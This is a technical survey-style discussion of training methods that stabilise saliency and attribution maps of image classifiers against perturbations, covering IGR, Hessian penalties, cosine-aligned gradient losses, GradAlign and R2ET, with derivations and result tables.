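They compared the cosine with the Pearson correlation by adding each to TRADES. The Pearson version reached a Kendall's correlation of 0.432 on MNIST, 0.579 on Fashion-MNIST and 0.524 on CIFAR-10. The cosine version scored higher on all three, narrowly on MNIST and by 0.17 on CIFAR-10, where the Pearson term left the maps less stable than TRADES alone. This is the best evidence for preferring the cosine in practice, though it would be stronger if the paper specified whether the Pearson version also reused the TRADES images or ran a separate search.

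### Measured angles in the follow-up work

In theory, IGR should shrink the angle between clean and attacked maps. In their 2023 paper on worst-case bounds, Wang and Kong measured this angle under a prediction attack, which limits the total length of the perturbation, and under the top-k attack on the map, which limits the change in each pixel.

| Dataset | Prediction attack, TRADES | With IGR | Map attack, TRADES | With IGR |
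|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 2.84° | 2.91° | 15.99° | 17.59° |
| Fashion-MNIST | 8.35° | 7.73° | 13.70° | 15.09° |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.91° | 1.80° | 22.98° | 23.24° |

IGR reduced the average angle on two of the three datasets under the prediction attack, but increased it on all three under the map attack. Training only on prediction attacks could well produce this pattern, although the differences are small. The map attack also allows much larger perturbations, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the attack's target.

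The larger angles count against the idea that IGR stabilises rankings by keeping the map's direction fixed. On Fashion-MNIST under the map attack, AdvAAT had an average angle of 9.4 degrees and a Kendall's correlation of 0.58, while TRADES with IGR had 15.1 degrees and 0.66. The angles and correlations may not be fully comparable, since the Kendall scores are identical to those of 2022 but the stated attack limits differ.

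With IGR, Wang and Kong's theoretical upper bound on the angle shrinks from 33 to 27 degrees on MNIST, from 52 to 44 on Fashion-MNIST and from 36 to 35 on CIFAR-10. They note that networks with a higher Kendall's correlation tend to have a smaller upper bound. The bound measures flatness around the image through second derivatives, so IGR may flatten the network there without reducing the average angle that this attack achieves.

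A later experiment on CIFAR-10 is much more favourable to IGR. Wang and Kong (2024), in *Certified ℓ2 Attribution Robustness via Uniformly Smoothed Attributions*, attacked the maps with a limit on the perturbation's total length. Kendall's correlation for IG maps was 0.784 under IGR training, 0.503 under TRADES and 0.510 under IG-NORM. For plain gradient maps, which the IGR loss does not include, it was 0.755 under IGR and 0.464 under TRADES. IGR's lead over TRADES on IG maps is 0.28 here, compared with 0.004 in the 2022 table. The different limit on the attack may be responsible, but Wang and Kong do not discuss the discrepancy.

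The main purpose of that paper is a guarantee for smoothed maps, which average the map over random points in a ball around the image. Wang and Kong limit how far the smoothed map can move, as a vector, when the image changes. From a map $h$ and a largest possible movement $a$ they derive a minimum cosine of

$$\frac{\|h\|}{\sqrt{\|h\|^2 + a^2}}.$$

For MNIST perturbations of length 0.5, the highest minimum cosine similarity that Wang and Kong report is 0.64 with IGR, compared with 0.59 with IG-NORM and 0.51 with ordinary training. But their formula gives the cosine for a movement at right angles to the map. A movement that also points partly backward turns the map further, and the true minimum is $\sqrt{1 - a^2/\|h\|^2}$, which Wang and Kong used in 2023. A value of 0.64 corresponds to a movement 1.2 times as long as the map, which is enough to reverse it. None of their 200,000 attacks per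 setting went below the stated minimum, but the limit on the movement does not by itself guarantee a minimum.

Published tests of IGR cover only small images. On ImageNet, Wang and Kong tested only an ordinarily trained network because, they said, existing attribution attacks and defences do not scale that far. Comparisons from 2026 focus on other methods. *Consistent Evidence, Robust Recognition* (2026) fine-tunes ImageNet models with six attribution regularisers, including R2ET but not IGR, and measures stability when the image is flipped rather than attacked. The main comparison in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* covers adversarial training, an explicit curvature penalty and an optimiser that seeks flat minima, on a ten-class subset of ImageNet. The paper's own method, a larger learning rate, made gradient maps more stable with about a quarter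 of the compute of the curvature penalty. A useful test of IGR on photographs would therefore also have to tune the baseline's learning rate.

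## Aligning gradients at random nearby inputs

IGR takes its perturbed images from adversarial training, so it needs at least as much computation as adversarial training. Joo and colleagues instead draw one random point near each training image and penalise both the angle and the distance between the input gradients at the two points. They developed this loss in response to earlier methods that penalise the Hessian, which also avoids a search for adversarial images.

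### Hessian penalties

A small perturbation $\delta$ changes the input gradient by about $H\delta$, so a network with a small Hessian $H$ has a stable gradient map. Dombrowski and colleagues, in their 2020 paper, therefore add the squared Frobenius norm of the Hessian, which is the sum of its squared entries, to the classification loss $\ell$:

$$\ell(x,y) + \zeta\,\|H(x)\|_F^2.$$

A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 input values, so its Hessian has about 9.4 million entries, and computing them all takes one backward pass per input value. In the R2ET paper, Chen and colleagues used the exact norm only on three tabular datasets for this reason. Dombrowski and colleagues estimate it with a random vector $v$ whose entries are independent draws from a standard normal distribution. The product of two different entries averages zero and the square of any entry averages one, so

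$$\mathbb{E}\,\|Hv\|^2 = \|H\|_F^2.$$

The software computes $Hv$ by differentiating the single number $v \cdot \nabla f(x)$, which takes one extra backward pass.

They trained 120 small networks on CIFAR-10 with different combinations of the penalty, weight decay and softplus, and measured the Pearson correlation between the maps of clean and noisy images. Even a weak penalty raised the correlation noticeably, and a strong one brought it close to 1 but lowered accuracy. With noise whose standard deviation was 2.5% of the pixel range, gradient maps had a correlation of 0.73 in a network with all three and 0.32 in a ReLU network with none. For IG maps, the correlations were 0.82 and 0.53.

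Wang, Ramkumar and colleagues (2020), in *Smoothed Geometry for Robust Attribution*, wanted a penalty that works on ReLU networks, whose logits have a zero Hessian. They use the Hessian of the classification loss instead, which is not zero because the softmax is curved:

$$\tilde H = W\big(\mathrm{diag}(p) - p\,p^{\top}\big)W^{\top}.$$

Here the columns of $W$ are the input gradients of the logits, and $p$ is the vector of class probabilities. The penalty is the largest eigenvalue of $\tilde H$. In tests on CIFAR-10 with attribution attacks, its maps were about as stable as those from adversarial training, and sometimes more stable. IG-NORM's maps were the most stable, but it took longer to train and lost more accuracy.

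With two classes, the largest eigenvalue is $p_1 p_2\,\|g^1 - g^2\|^2$, where $g^1$ and $g^2$ are the two logit gradients. A network can lower it by shrinking the difference between the gradients or by becoming more confident. For the same gradients, the eigenvalue is 25 times smaller at probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01 than at 0.5 and 0.5. Neither reduces how much a logit's gradient map turns between neighbouring images. The penalty limits how fast the gradient of the loss changes, but it controls the logit maps only indirectly.

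### Shrinking the gradient without turning it

Joo and colleagues make a more general objection, which also applies to penalties on the Euclidean change in the gradient, $\|\nabla f_y(x+\delta) - \nabla f_y(x)\|$. Suppose we multiply the weights and biases of a network's last layer by 0.1. Every logit shrinks tenfold, but their order stays the same, so the predicted classes don't change. Every input gradient also shrinks tenfold and keeps its direction. If the gradients at two nearby points were $(3, 4)$ and $(4, 3)$, they are now $(0.3, 0.4)$ and $(0.4, 0.3)$. The Euclidean change falls from 1.41 to 0.14, and the Hessian norm also falls tenfold. But the cosine between the two gradients is still 0.96, and the maps are identical to the originals once normalised for display. Kendall's correlation and top-k overlap don't change either.

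Shrinking the network this way also raises the classification loss, which depends on the size of the logits. Suppose there are two classes and the true class's logit is 5 higher than the other's in the original network, giving a loss of 0.007. After the scaling, the difference is 0.5 and the loss is 0.474. The Euclidean penalty falls by 1.27, so shrinking the network lowers the total loss only if the penalty's weight is above about 0.37. Training is therefore more likely to shrink the gradients this way when the regularisation is strong.

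Joo and colleagues illustrate the problem with two-layer networks trained on artificial data with two input features. In one network, they added a term that favours uncertain predictions. The gradients at two nearby points came closer together in Euclidean distance, but mainly because both became shorter. They still pointed in very different directions.

In larger networks, Hessian penalties make saliency maps change direction less, although part of their effect may be to shrink gradients. Dombrowski and colleagues found that their penalty reduced the Hessian norm considerably while hardly changing the norms of the weights. It also improved stability as measured by the Pearson correlation, which ignores scale.

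### The cosine criterion and its upper bound

Joo and colleagues propose a measure that depends only on the angle between the two gradients, the cosine robust criterion:

$$\Gamma_{\cos}(x,\delta) = \tfrac12\Big(1 - \cos\big(\nabla f_y(x+\delta),\, \nabla f_y(x)\big)\Big).$$

The criterion is 0 when the gradients point the same way, ½ when they are at right angles and 1 when they point in opposite directions. Multiplying the network's output by a positive number $\alpha$ multiplies both the dot product of the gradients and the product of their lengths by $\alpha^2$. The two factors cancel, so the criterion stays the same.

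Their Theorem 6 relates the criterion to the Hessian. Write $g$ for the gradient at $x$, $g'$ for the gradient at $x + \epsilon u$, where $u$ is a vector of length 1, and $\theta$ for the angle between $g$ and $g'$. The bound follows from a comparison of lengths:

1. If $\theta$ is less than 90 degrees, the shortest distance from the tip of $g'$ to the line through $g$ is $\|g'\|\sin\theta$. The distance between the tips of the two gradients can't be smaller than this, so $\sin\theta \le \|g'-g\|/\|g'\|$. For such angles, $\tfrac12(1-\cos\theta)$ is at most $\sin\theta$.
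2. If $\theta$ is 90 degrees or more, the distance between the tips is at least $\|g'\|$. The ratio is then at least 1, and the criterion is never more than 1.
3. In both cases, $\Gamma_{\cos} \le \|g'-g\|/\|g'\|$. For a small radius $\epsilon$, $g'-g$ is about $\epsilon H u$, whose length is at most $\epsilon\|H\|_F$.

This gives

$$\Gamma_{\cos}(x,\epsilon u) \;\le\; \frac{\epsilon\,\|H(x)\|_F + O(\epsilon^2)}{\|\nabla f_y(x+\epsilon u)\|}.$$

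The bound depends on the Hessian norm divided by the gradient's length, and scaling the network changes both by the same factor. A penalty on the Hessian alone can therefore favor a network with a higher bound. For example, a network with a Hessian norm of 0.5 and gradients of length 1 has a lower Hessian penalty than one with a Hessian norm of 1 and gradients of length 10, but its bound is five times as high.

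The bound is loose when the gradient changes little. If $\|g'-g\|$ is a tenth of $\|g'\|$, the theorem limits the criterion to at most 0.1, which corresponds to a cosine of at least 0.8. But the first step of the derivation shows that $\sin\theta$ is at most 0.1, so the cosine is at least 0.995. Joo and colleagues tightened the bound slightly by replacing $\|H\|_F$ with $\|Hu\|$, then compared it with the measured cosine distance in small CIFAR-10 networks. The two followed each other closely, so the ratio is a useful guide to how far the map turns, though it overstates the amount.

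### Why the loss also includes a Euclidean term

Joo and colleagues argue that adding only the cosine criterion to the classification loss could make training unstable, because the criterion doesn't limit how the gradient's length varies. For example, if the gradient at a distance $t$ from the image, in some direction, is $(1 - t/\epsilon)\,v$ for a fixed vector $v$, it points the same way as at the image up to the radius $\epsilon$, and the cosine penalty is zero. Just past the radius, the gradient points the opposite way, and every score in the map has changed sign. A Euclidean penalty would be positive as soon as the gradient began to shorten, and at $t = \epsilon/2$ the penalty would equal half the length of $v$.

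There may be another reason to control the length of the input gradients. In *The Hidden Pitfalls of the Cosine Similarity Loss*, Draganov and colleagues prove that optimising the cosine similarity between two points makes them grow in magnitude, and that the derivative of the similarity goes to zero as they grow. The points grow because the derivative is always at right angles to the vector. For example, moving a vector of length 5 by 1 at right angles increases its length to $\sqrt{26}$, or about 5.1. This result is about the vectors with which networks represent their inputs, which a loss can move directly. It may apply less strictly to input gradients, because training can move them only by changing the weights. If input gradients do grow, the Euclidean term opposes the growth because it increases with their length, so the sensitivity to scale that makes it a poor measure of stability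 is useful here.

Joo and colleagues observed one failure when the cosine term had a large weight. The gradient map always highlighted edges, whatever the input. It was very stable under noise but did poorly on insertion, a test of whether the highest-scored pixels are enough to restore the prediction. The Euclidean term does not directly fix this, because both terms are zero if a network's gradient is the same at every point. Only the classification loss encourages the gradient to vary with the input, so the weight on the cosine term has to be moderate even in the combined loss.

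### Training with one random neighbour

The final loss is

$$\ell(x,y) + \mathbb{E}_{\delta}\Big[\lambda_{\cos}\,\Gamma_{\cos}(x,\delta) + \lambda_2\,\big\|\nabla f_y(x+\delta) - \nabla f_y(x)\big\|\Big],$$

where each entry of $\delta$ is an independent, uniform draw between $-\epsilon$ and $\epsilon$. For every batch, Joo and colleagues' algorithm goes through these steps:

1. Draw one $\delta$ for each image.
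2. Compute the input gradient of the true class's logit at the clean image, and treat it as a constant from then on.
3. Compute the same gradient at $x + \delta$.
4. Add the two weighted penalties to the classification loss at the clean image.
5. Update the weights, differentiating the penalties only through the gradient at $x+\delta$.

Treating the clean gradient as a constant made training about 25% faster, with no significant effect on accuracy or stability. The incentive to shrink gradients remains, even though the network can no longer shorten the target in the same update. For example, if both gradients have length 1 and the angle between them stays at 60 degrees, shrinking the gradient at $x+\delta$ to length ½ minimizes the Euclidean distance. The cosine term is therefore still needed.

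All the networks, including those trained without a penalty, use softplus with $\beta = 3$ in place of ReLU. The loss would also work with ReLU, unlike a penalty on the logits' Hessian. Joo and colleagues' published code defaults to ReLU, and to $\beta = 20$ if the user switches to softplus, so a replication has to set both the activation and $\beta$.

The Euclidean term is closely related to the Hessian penalty. For small $\epsilon$, the average squared change in the gradient is

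$$\mathbb{E}\,\|H\delta\|^2 = \frac{\epsilon^2}{3}\,\|H\|_F^2,$$

which is Dombrowski and colleagues' penalty multiplied by a constant. The random neighbour gives an estimate of it without second derivatives with respect to the input, which makes each update cheaper. At a larger $\epsilon$, the neighbour also captures changes that the Hessian at the image misses, including the jumps in a ReLU network's gradient.

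A random neighbour is a poor substitute for an attacker if the map is sensitive in only a few directions. Suppose the Hessian of a CIFAR-10 network has a single non-zero eigenvalue, with an eigenvector that spreads evenly over all 3,072 input values. An attacker who moves every value by $\epsilon$, up or down to match the eigenvector, changes the gradient $\sqrt{3 \times 3072} = 96$ times as much as a typical random perturbation within the same limits. If all the eigenvalues are equal, the attacker changes it only 1.7 times as much. Reducing the random changes to exactly zero would protect the map in every direction, but training stops well before that, and the average change can be small even when the change in one direction is large. Joo and colleagues therefore aim only for "probable robustness".

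### Results under random noise

Joo and colleagues trained a three-layer network called LeNet and a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, and a ResNet-18 on ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet. To measure stability, they made ten noisy copies of each test image by adding uniform noise of up to 16 brightness levels (out of 255). They then averaged the cosine similarity between the saliency maps of the clean and noisy images.

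They did this for four kinds of saliency map: the input gradient; input × gradient, which multiplies each gradient entry by the pixel's value; guided backpropagation, which discards negative signals on the way back through the network; and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which distributes the class score backward layer by layer. The following results are from Joo and colleagues' preprint.

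| Network | Penalty | Clean accuracy | Gradient | Input × gradient | Guided backprop. | LRP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, LeNet | None | 86.8% | 0.760 | 0.749 | 0.897 | 0.980 |
| | Hessian | 86.3% | 0.872 | 0.861 | 0.960 | 0.993 |
| | Euclidean | 86.4% | 0.881 | 0.873 | 0.963 | 0.992 |
| | Euclidean + cosine | 86.1% | 0.895 | 0.887 | 0.966 | 0.992 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | None | 94.0% | 0.724 | 0.708 | 0.902 | 0.972 |
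| | Hessian | 93.3% | 0.864 | 0.852 | 0.961 | 0.988 |
| | Euclidean | 93.3% | 0.908 | 0.898 | 0.976 | 0.988 |
| | Euclidean + cosine | 93.0% | 0.931 | 0.924 | 0.974 | 0.989 |
| ImageNet-100, ResNet-18 | None | 79.0% | 0.790 | 0.777 | 0.909 | 0.948 |
| | Hessian | 78.9% | 0.830 | 0.816 | 0.886 | 0.947 |
| | Euclidean | 78.0% | 0.913 | 0.903 | 0.956 | 0.970 |
| | Euclidean + cosine | 78.0% | 0.942 | 0.934 | 0.971 | 0.976 |

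Most of the improvement comes from the Euclidean term. For gradient maps on ImageNet-100, it raises the cosine similarity from 0.790 to 0.913, and adding the cosine term raises it to 0.942. The Euclidean term alone achieves 81% of the combined gain there, and about 90% on both CIFAR-10 networks. However, differences between cosines near 1 understate changes in angle. The ImageNet-100 similarities correspond to angles of 38, 24 and 20 degrees, so the cosine term removes about a sixth of the angle that the Euclidean term leaves.

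This is a surprisingly good result for a penalty that a network can satisfy by shrinking its gradients. The classification loss probably prevents much of the shrinking at the penalty strengths Joo and colleagues used, since they rejected any setting that lowered accuracy by more than one point. Their table has no row for the cosine term alone, so it doesn't show whether that term could achieve most of the gain without the Euclidean term.

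Joo and colleagues also chose the settings in a way that favours the combined loss. Among the settings that met the accuracy limit, they picked the one with the highest similarity for gradient maps, the same score reported in the table's gradient column. The combined loss has two weights to tune and includes the Euclidean penalty as the special case $\lambda_{\cos} = 0$, so a thorough search would almost always find a setting at least as good as the best Euclidean one. They trained each setting three times, but the table doesn't show the variation between runs. The gain of 0.014 on LeNet could be partly due to this way of choosing settings. The gain of 0.029 on ImageNet-100 is more convincing because it came with no further loss of accuracy.

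The Euclidean penalty also beats the Hessian penalty on gradient maps in all three networks. The fairest comparison is the ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, because accuracy is 93.3% with either penalty. Similarity there is 0.908 with the Euclidean penalty and 0.864 with the Hessian. The gap is twice as large on ImageNet-100, but the Euclidean network lost 1 point of accuracy there and the Hessian network only 0.1. A stronger Hessian penalty might have narrowed the gap, but no stronger setting tested was within the accuracy limit.

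Input × gradient maps behave much like the gradient maps. Guided backpropagation and LRP change the rules of backpropagation, so none of the penalties acts on their maps directly, and the cosine term matters less. For guided backpropagation, the cosine term makes no consistent difference on CIFAR-10, and the Hessian penalty makes the maps on ImageNet-100 less stable than using no penalty. LRP maps have a similarity of at least 0.947 under every method, so there is little left to improve.

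Joo and colleagues also measured similarity with the Pearson correlation and SSIM, which rates how alike two pictures look, but neither is a rank correlation. If the scores in the clean and noisy maps were jointly normal with mean zero, the arcsine formula would give a Kendall's correlation of 0.58 for the unpenalised ImageNet-100 network, 0.73 with the Euclidean penalty and 0.78 with both penalties. Under those assumptions, even the most stable gradient maps order about one pair of features in nine differently after random noise, a milder change than an attack.

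The test also uses the same kind of noise as the training and the same cosine as one of the loss terms, so it mainly shows that the networks learned what they were trained to do. Joo and colleagues also ran an attack designed to give each gradient map the shape of a picture frame. In their example images, traces of the frame appear in the maps of the Hessian and Euclidean networks, while with the combined loss the scores stay on the object. They scored the attack over the whole test set by insertion rather than by comparing the maps, and the combined loss did best for gradient maps in the three networks above.

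On LeNet, the combined loss gave more stable gradient maps (0.895) than ART (0.837) or ATEX (0.771), which trains one network to imitate another's smoothed behaviour. The ART comparison doesn't show whether the gradient at a neighbour is a better target than the image, because ART searches for perturbed inputs and was not designed for random noise.

### The same cosine in fast adversarial training

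Two years earlier, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, had used almost the same cosine term for a different purpose. They studied a fast form of adversarial training that finds each perturbed image in a single step, by moving every pixel by the full $\epsilon$ in the direction that increases the loss. This training can collapse suddenly. In one CIFAR-10 run, the network learned to resist only the single-step attack. Around epoch 23, its accuracy under a strong, multi-step attack fell from 40.1% to 0.0%, while its accuracy under the single-step attack jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%.

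A single step finds the worst perturbation if the loss gradient is constant throughout the allowed neighbourhood. Andriushchenko and Flammarion therefore measured the cosine between the loss gradients at an image and at a random point nearby. During the collapse, it dropped from 0.95 to 0.05 within one epoch. In a network with a single layer of four filters, they traced the drop to one filter, which had turned into an edge detector that amplified noise. Setting this filter to zero raised the cosine from 0.08 to 0.71. They could not find individual filters responsible for the collapse in deep networks, so they added a penalty, GradAlign, to keep the cosine high:

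$$\mathbb{E}_{\delta}\big[1 - \cos\big(\nabla_x \ell(x,y),\, \nabla_x \ell(x+\delta,y)\big)\big].$$

With this penalty, single-step training no longer collapsed, even with perturbations of up to 32/255 or over 200 epochs. The penalty made single-step training take about three times as long.

Joo and colleagues cite GradAlign and describe their own work as the first to use the cosine distance to make saliency maps robust. Their cosine term differs from GradAlign's by a factor of ½ and uses the gradient of a logit instead of the loss. With two classes, the loss gradient is parallel to the difference between the two logit gradients, so its direction can stay the same even when a single logit's map changes. For example, suppose the true class's gradient changes from $(1, 3)$ to $(1, -3)$ and the other class's gradient changes from $(0, 3)$ to $(0, -3)$. The difference is $(1, 0)$ both times,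 so GradAlign's penalty is zero, but the cosine between the true class's two maps is −0.8. Training with GradAlign therefore doesn't guarantee stable logit maps.

GradAlign also has no Euclidean term, but Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained with it stably. Their training used adversarial images, which may have kept the gradients short because a network with a steep loss does badly on them. Joo and colleagues classify only clean images, so their training lacks this restraint. GradAlign's networks withstood 50-step attacks, so alignment at random points can help against perturbations that an attacker chooses. This evidence is limited, though, because the attacks targeted only predictions and training already included a one-step attack.

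Niu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Fast Adversarial Training with Noise Augmentation*, later found that GradAlign was more complicated than its purpose required. Aligning the logits at the two points instead of the gradients halved the training time and made predictions more robust. Simply adding noise to the training images, without any alignment, also worked. Steady logits don't guarantee steady gradient directions, so these simpler methods may not work for saliency maps. But Joo and colleagues' main comparison doesn't include a network trained on noisy images without a gradient penalty, so it doesn't show how much of the gain in stability comes from the noise alone.

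## Training on the gaps between ranked features

A high cosine similarity between two saliency maps still allows most pairs of features with similar scores to swap ranks. Two features swap ranks exactly when the gap between their scores changes sign, so a loss can also act on the gaps. R2ET, described in *Training for Stable Explanation for Free* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2024), widens the gaps between the top k features and the rest, and adds a Hessian penalty to keep the gaps from changing quickly.

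### The cost of smoothing every pair

The 3,072 input values of a CIFAR-10 image make 4,717,056 pairs, each a term in a smoothed Kendall's correlation. Storing one 32-bit number per pair takes about 19 MB, or 2.4 GB for a batch of 128 images, and backpropagation keeps several such arrays. For a single 224 × 224 colour image, one array takes about 45 GB. Comparing only the top 100 features with the others reduces the CIFAR-10 count to 297,200 pairs. Chen and colleagues argue that leaving out the other pairs loses little, because people look only at the top features.

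They also considered passing each gap through a sigmoid, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1, but rejected it because its gradient, like that of the hyperbolic tangent, can vanish at wide gaps. A vanishing gradient is harmless for a pair in the right order, but it leaves a pair that is badly out of order almost uncorrected. Scores can also be too small for the sigmoid's curve to matter. In their ordinary network for the Adult dataset, every gradient entry is below about 0.15, where a plain sigmoid is nearly a straight line, and a steeper one would have vanishing gradients again. R2ET therefore uses the gap itself, which has the same slope everywhere.

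### Ranking thickness

Write $I_i(x)$ for the score of feature $i$, here the gradient of the predicted class's probability, and $h(x,i,j) = I_i(x) - I_j(x)$ for the gap between features $i$ and $j$, where $i$ ranks higher on the clean input. The ranking thickness of the pair is

$$\Theta(x,i,j) = \mathbb{E}_{x'}\left[\int_0^1 h\big((1-t)x + tx',\, i,\, j\big)\,dt\right].$$

This is the average gap along the straight line from $x$ to a perturbed input $x'$, averaged again over $x'$, which can be chosen at random or by an attack. The top-k thickness is the mean of this quantity over all $k(d-k)$ pairs of a top-k feature and a feature outside the top k.

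A pair of features can swap order even when its thickness is positive. If the gap falls steadily from 0.2 at $x$ to −0.1 at $x'$, the thickness is 0.05, but the features have swapped by $x'$. In their 2022 preprint, Chen and colleagues first defined thickness as a probability, the share of the line on which feature $i$ is ahead, which is ⅔ in this example. This probability tracks swaps more directly, but it changes in jumps as the scores change, so they trained on the average gap.

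Computing the thickness takes many gradients, so R2ET relies on a lower bound. Let $H_i$ be row $i$ of the Hessian, which is the gradient of $I_i$, and let $\delta = x' - x$ have length at most $\epsilon$. To first order, $I_i(x+t\delta) \approx I_i(x) + t\,H_i\cdot\delta$. Subtracting the same expression for feature $j$ and averaging over $t$ gives $h(x,i,j) + \tfrac12(H_i - H_j)\cdot\delta$. This is smallest when $\delta$ points directly against $H_i - H_j$, so

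$$\Theta(x,i,j) \;\ge\; h(x,i,j) - \frac{\epsilon}{2}\,\|H_i(x) - H_j(x)\|.$$

Chen and colleagues state this as a proposition, but their proof omits the higher-order terms, so the proposition is exact only where the gradient changes linearly.

The bound involves the difference between two rows and not the size of the whole Hessian. Take the two-feature Hessians

$$A = \begin{pmatrix}1 & -1\\ -1 & 1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad B = \begin{pmatrix}1 & 1\\ 1 & 1\end{pmatrix}.$$

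$A$ and $B$ both have norm 2, so a Hessian penalty is the same for both. The rows of $A$ differ by $(2,-2)$, so a perturbation can raise one score while lowering the other. The two scores can't swap order under $B$, because its rows are equal and every perturbation changes both scores by the same amount.

### The R2ET loss

With $\ell$ for the classification loss, R2ET minimises

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\ell(x,y) - \lambda_1 \sum_{i=1}^{k}\sum_{j=k+1}^{d} h(x,i,j) + \lambda_2\,\|H(x)\|\Big].$$

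The double sum takes little compute because the gaps are linear in the scores. Every top feature appears in $d-k$ pairs with a plus sign, and every other feature appears in $k$ pairs with a minus sign, so the software can multiply the top scores by $d-k$ and the rest by $-k$ and add them up. For the Hessian norm, it compares the input gradients at $x$ and at a point a tiny step away in the direction of the gradient's signs, then divides the difference by the step length. This measures curvature in that direction only. Chen and colleagues say the method adds two backward passes per example. Estimating the thickness itself from ten perturbed inputs, with ten points on each line, would take 200 passes.

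Another tested version, R2ET-mm, compares only the lowest-ranked of the top features with the highest-ranked of the others, since features far down the list are unlikely to reach the top. Setting $\lambda_2 = 0$ gives a gap-only version of each method.

Maximising the sum of the gaps can leave the closest pair poorly separated. With $k=2$, the total gap is 0.8 for the map $(0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1)$ and 1.24 for $(0.7, 0.11, 0.10, 0.09)$. The second map scores better under the loss, although the gap between its second and third features is 0.01 instead of 0.1. R2ET-mm ignores the long tail but still adds gaps, so it has the same weakness. Chen and colleagues mention other weightings, modelled on search-engine metrics, that account for position in the ranking, but leave them for future work. In the preprint, they also tried $e^{h}$ in place of $h$ and reported whichever gave better results. If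 training maximises this exponential, it gives the most weight to pairs that are already far apart.

### Where the target ranking comes from

The loss encourages each training step to preserve the previous step's feature ranking, since no correct ranking is supplied. When training starts from random weights, the early rankings are largely accidental, and the gap term favours whichever features happen to rank highest. Only the classification loss can then lower an irrelevant feature's rank.

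The alternative is to start from a network trained in the ordinary way and preserve its feature ranking. Chen and colleagues retrain such networks for at most ten epochs, stopping early if the overlap with the original ranking or the quality of the predictions drops much. On the three tabular datasets, the gap-only version's top-k overlap under attack rose from 97.5% to 100% on Adult and from 91.9% to 97.8% on COMPAS, and stayed at 100% on Bank. Full R2ET gained six points on Bank but lost seven on COMPAS. On CIFAR-10, they used only retraining because training a ResNet from scratch takes a long time.

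### A certified radius for three features

The gaps and the Hessian also determine how far an input can move before a ranking could change. Suppose that $\|H_i - H_j\|$ is at most $M_{ij}$ everywhere within a distance $\epsilon$ of $x$. A perturbation of length $\|\delta\|$ can then reduce the gap by at most $M_{ij}\|\delta\|$, so no pair changes order as long as

$$\|\delta\| < \min_{i,j}\frac{h(x,i,j)}{M_{ij}}, \qquad \|\delta\| \le \epsilon.$$

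For example, suppose three features have scores of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.3, with $M_{ij} = 2$ for every pair and $\epsilon$ large enough not to matter.

| Pair | Gap | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|
| Features 1 and 2 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Features 2 and 3 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Features 1 and 3 | 0.6 | 0.3 |

No perturbation shorter than 0.1 can change the ranking. If it only matters which feature ranks first, the pair of features 2 and 3 can be ignored and the radius is 0.2. This guarantee, unlike the thickness bound, needs no first-order approximation, because $M_{ij}$ covers the whole neighbourhood.

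$M_{ij}$ is hard to find for a deep network because it is a maximum over every input in the neighbourhood, and a search by sampling or gradient ascent can miss the highest value. If the search finds 2 but the true maximum is 8, the calculated radius of 0.1 is four times too large. Multiplying upper limits for the separate layers gives a provable upper limit, but it also multiplies their overestimates. If the limit for each of 18 layers is twice too high, the final limit is about 260,000 times too high, and the radius is too small by the same factor. In a ReLU network the gradient jumps, and no finite $M_{ij}$ accounts for a jump.

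The certified-robustness guarantee applies only to a network and an input for which someone has established $M_{ij}$. Chen and colleagues say that the connection with certified robustness justifies R2ET's stability in all attacks, but their experiments report attack results, not certified radii. Training with R2ET doesn't establish $M_{ij}$, since the loss contains the Hessian norm at the training points and the sum of the gaps rather than the smallest ratio. They found that training on the ratio directly hardly converged, although it worked for brief retraining on the tabular data.

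For images, the radius is probably very small. In their attacks on images and brain networks, almost every input had at least one feature drop out of the top k at the first step, because the scores are too close together. In the normalised MNIST maps, the highest score is around 0.01, so neighbours in a ranking of 784 pixels differ by roughly 0.00001 on average.

### The claimed equivalence with a min-max objective

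Chen and colleagues also state that the R2ET objective is equivalent to

$$\min_\theta \max_{\{\delta_{ij}\}} \; \mathbb{E}\Big[\ell(x,y) - \sum_{i=1}^{k}\sum_{j=k+1}^{d} h(x+\delta_{ij},\, i,\, j)\Big],$$

where every pair of features has its own perturbation $\delta_{ij}$. If this described an ordinary attack, R2ET would achieve the aim of min-max training without the search. The proof makes several changes along the way:

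1. It replaces the perturbation for each pair with a perturbation $\delta_i$ for each feature.
2. It approximates each perturbed score to first order, as $I_i(x) + H_i\cdot\delta_i$.
3. It lets the features share a total budget of $\epsilon$. Since every effect is now linear, the worst choice spends the whole budget on the feature with the longest weighted Hessian row.
4. It replaces the length of that row with the norm of the whole Hessian, on the grounds that one goes to zero only if the other does.

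A real attacker has a single perturbed image, in which all the scores change together. Every row of the matrices $A$ and $B$ above has length 1.41, so an attacker who perturbs one feature's score at a time reduces the gap by $1.41\epsilon$ for either matrix. With one shared image, the reduction is $2.83\epsilon$ for $A$ and zero for $B$. The special set of perturbations can therefore understate or overstate the damage of a real attack.

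The last step also does not prove an equivalence. Two penalties that reach zero together can still rank networks differently when neither is zero, and the Hessian of a useful deep network isn't zero. The min-max problem also evaluates the classification loss only at the clean input, so it does not train the network to resist misclassification. The argument supports penalising the Hessian alongside the gaps, but it does not establish that R2ET protects against the perturbations that min-max training searches for.

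### Enlarging the gaps by rescaling

Scaling down a network's last layer lowers a Euclidean penalty, and scaling it up widens R2ET's gaps. Neither changes the rank of any feature. If the scores are gradients of a logit, the Hessian grows by the same factor as the gaps, so scaling up lowers the sum of the gap and Hessian penalties whenever the weighted gaps exceed the weighted Hessian norm. Only the classification loss then limits the scaling.

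R2ET uses gradients of a probability, so in a confident network the incentive is instead to shrink the logits. With two classes, let $m(x)$ be the difference between their logits and $p$ the probability of the predicted class. The map is $p(1-p)\nabla m$, and $p(1-p)$ is close to zero when the network is nearly certain. At $m = 5$, $p$ is 0.993. Scaling the logits down until $m = 1.54$ lowers $p$ to 0.82 and makes every gap 6.7 times as large without changing the ranking. In a piecewise-linear network, this raises the Hessian norm of the probability by only about a third, so the second penalty does little to discourage it.

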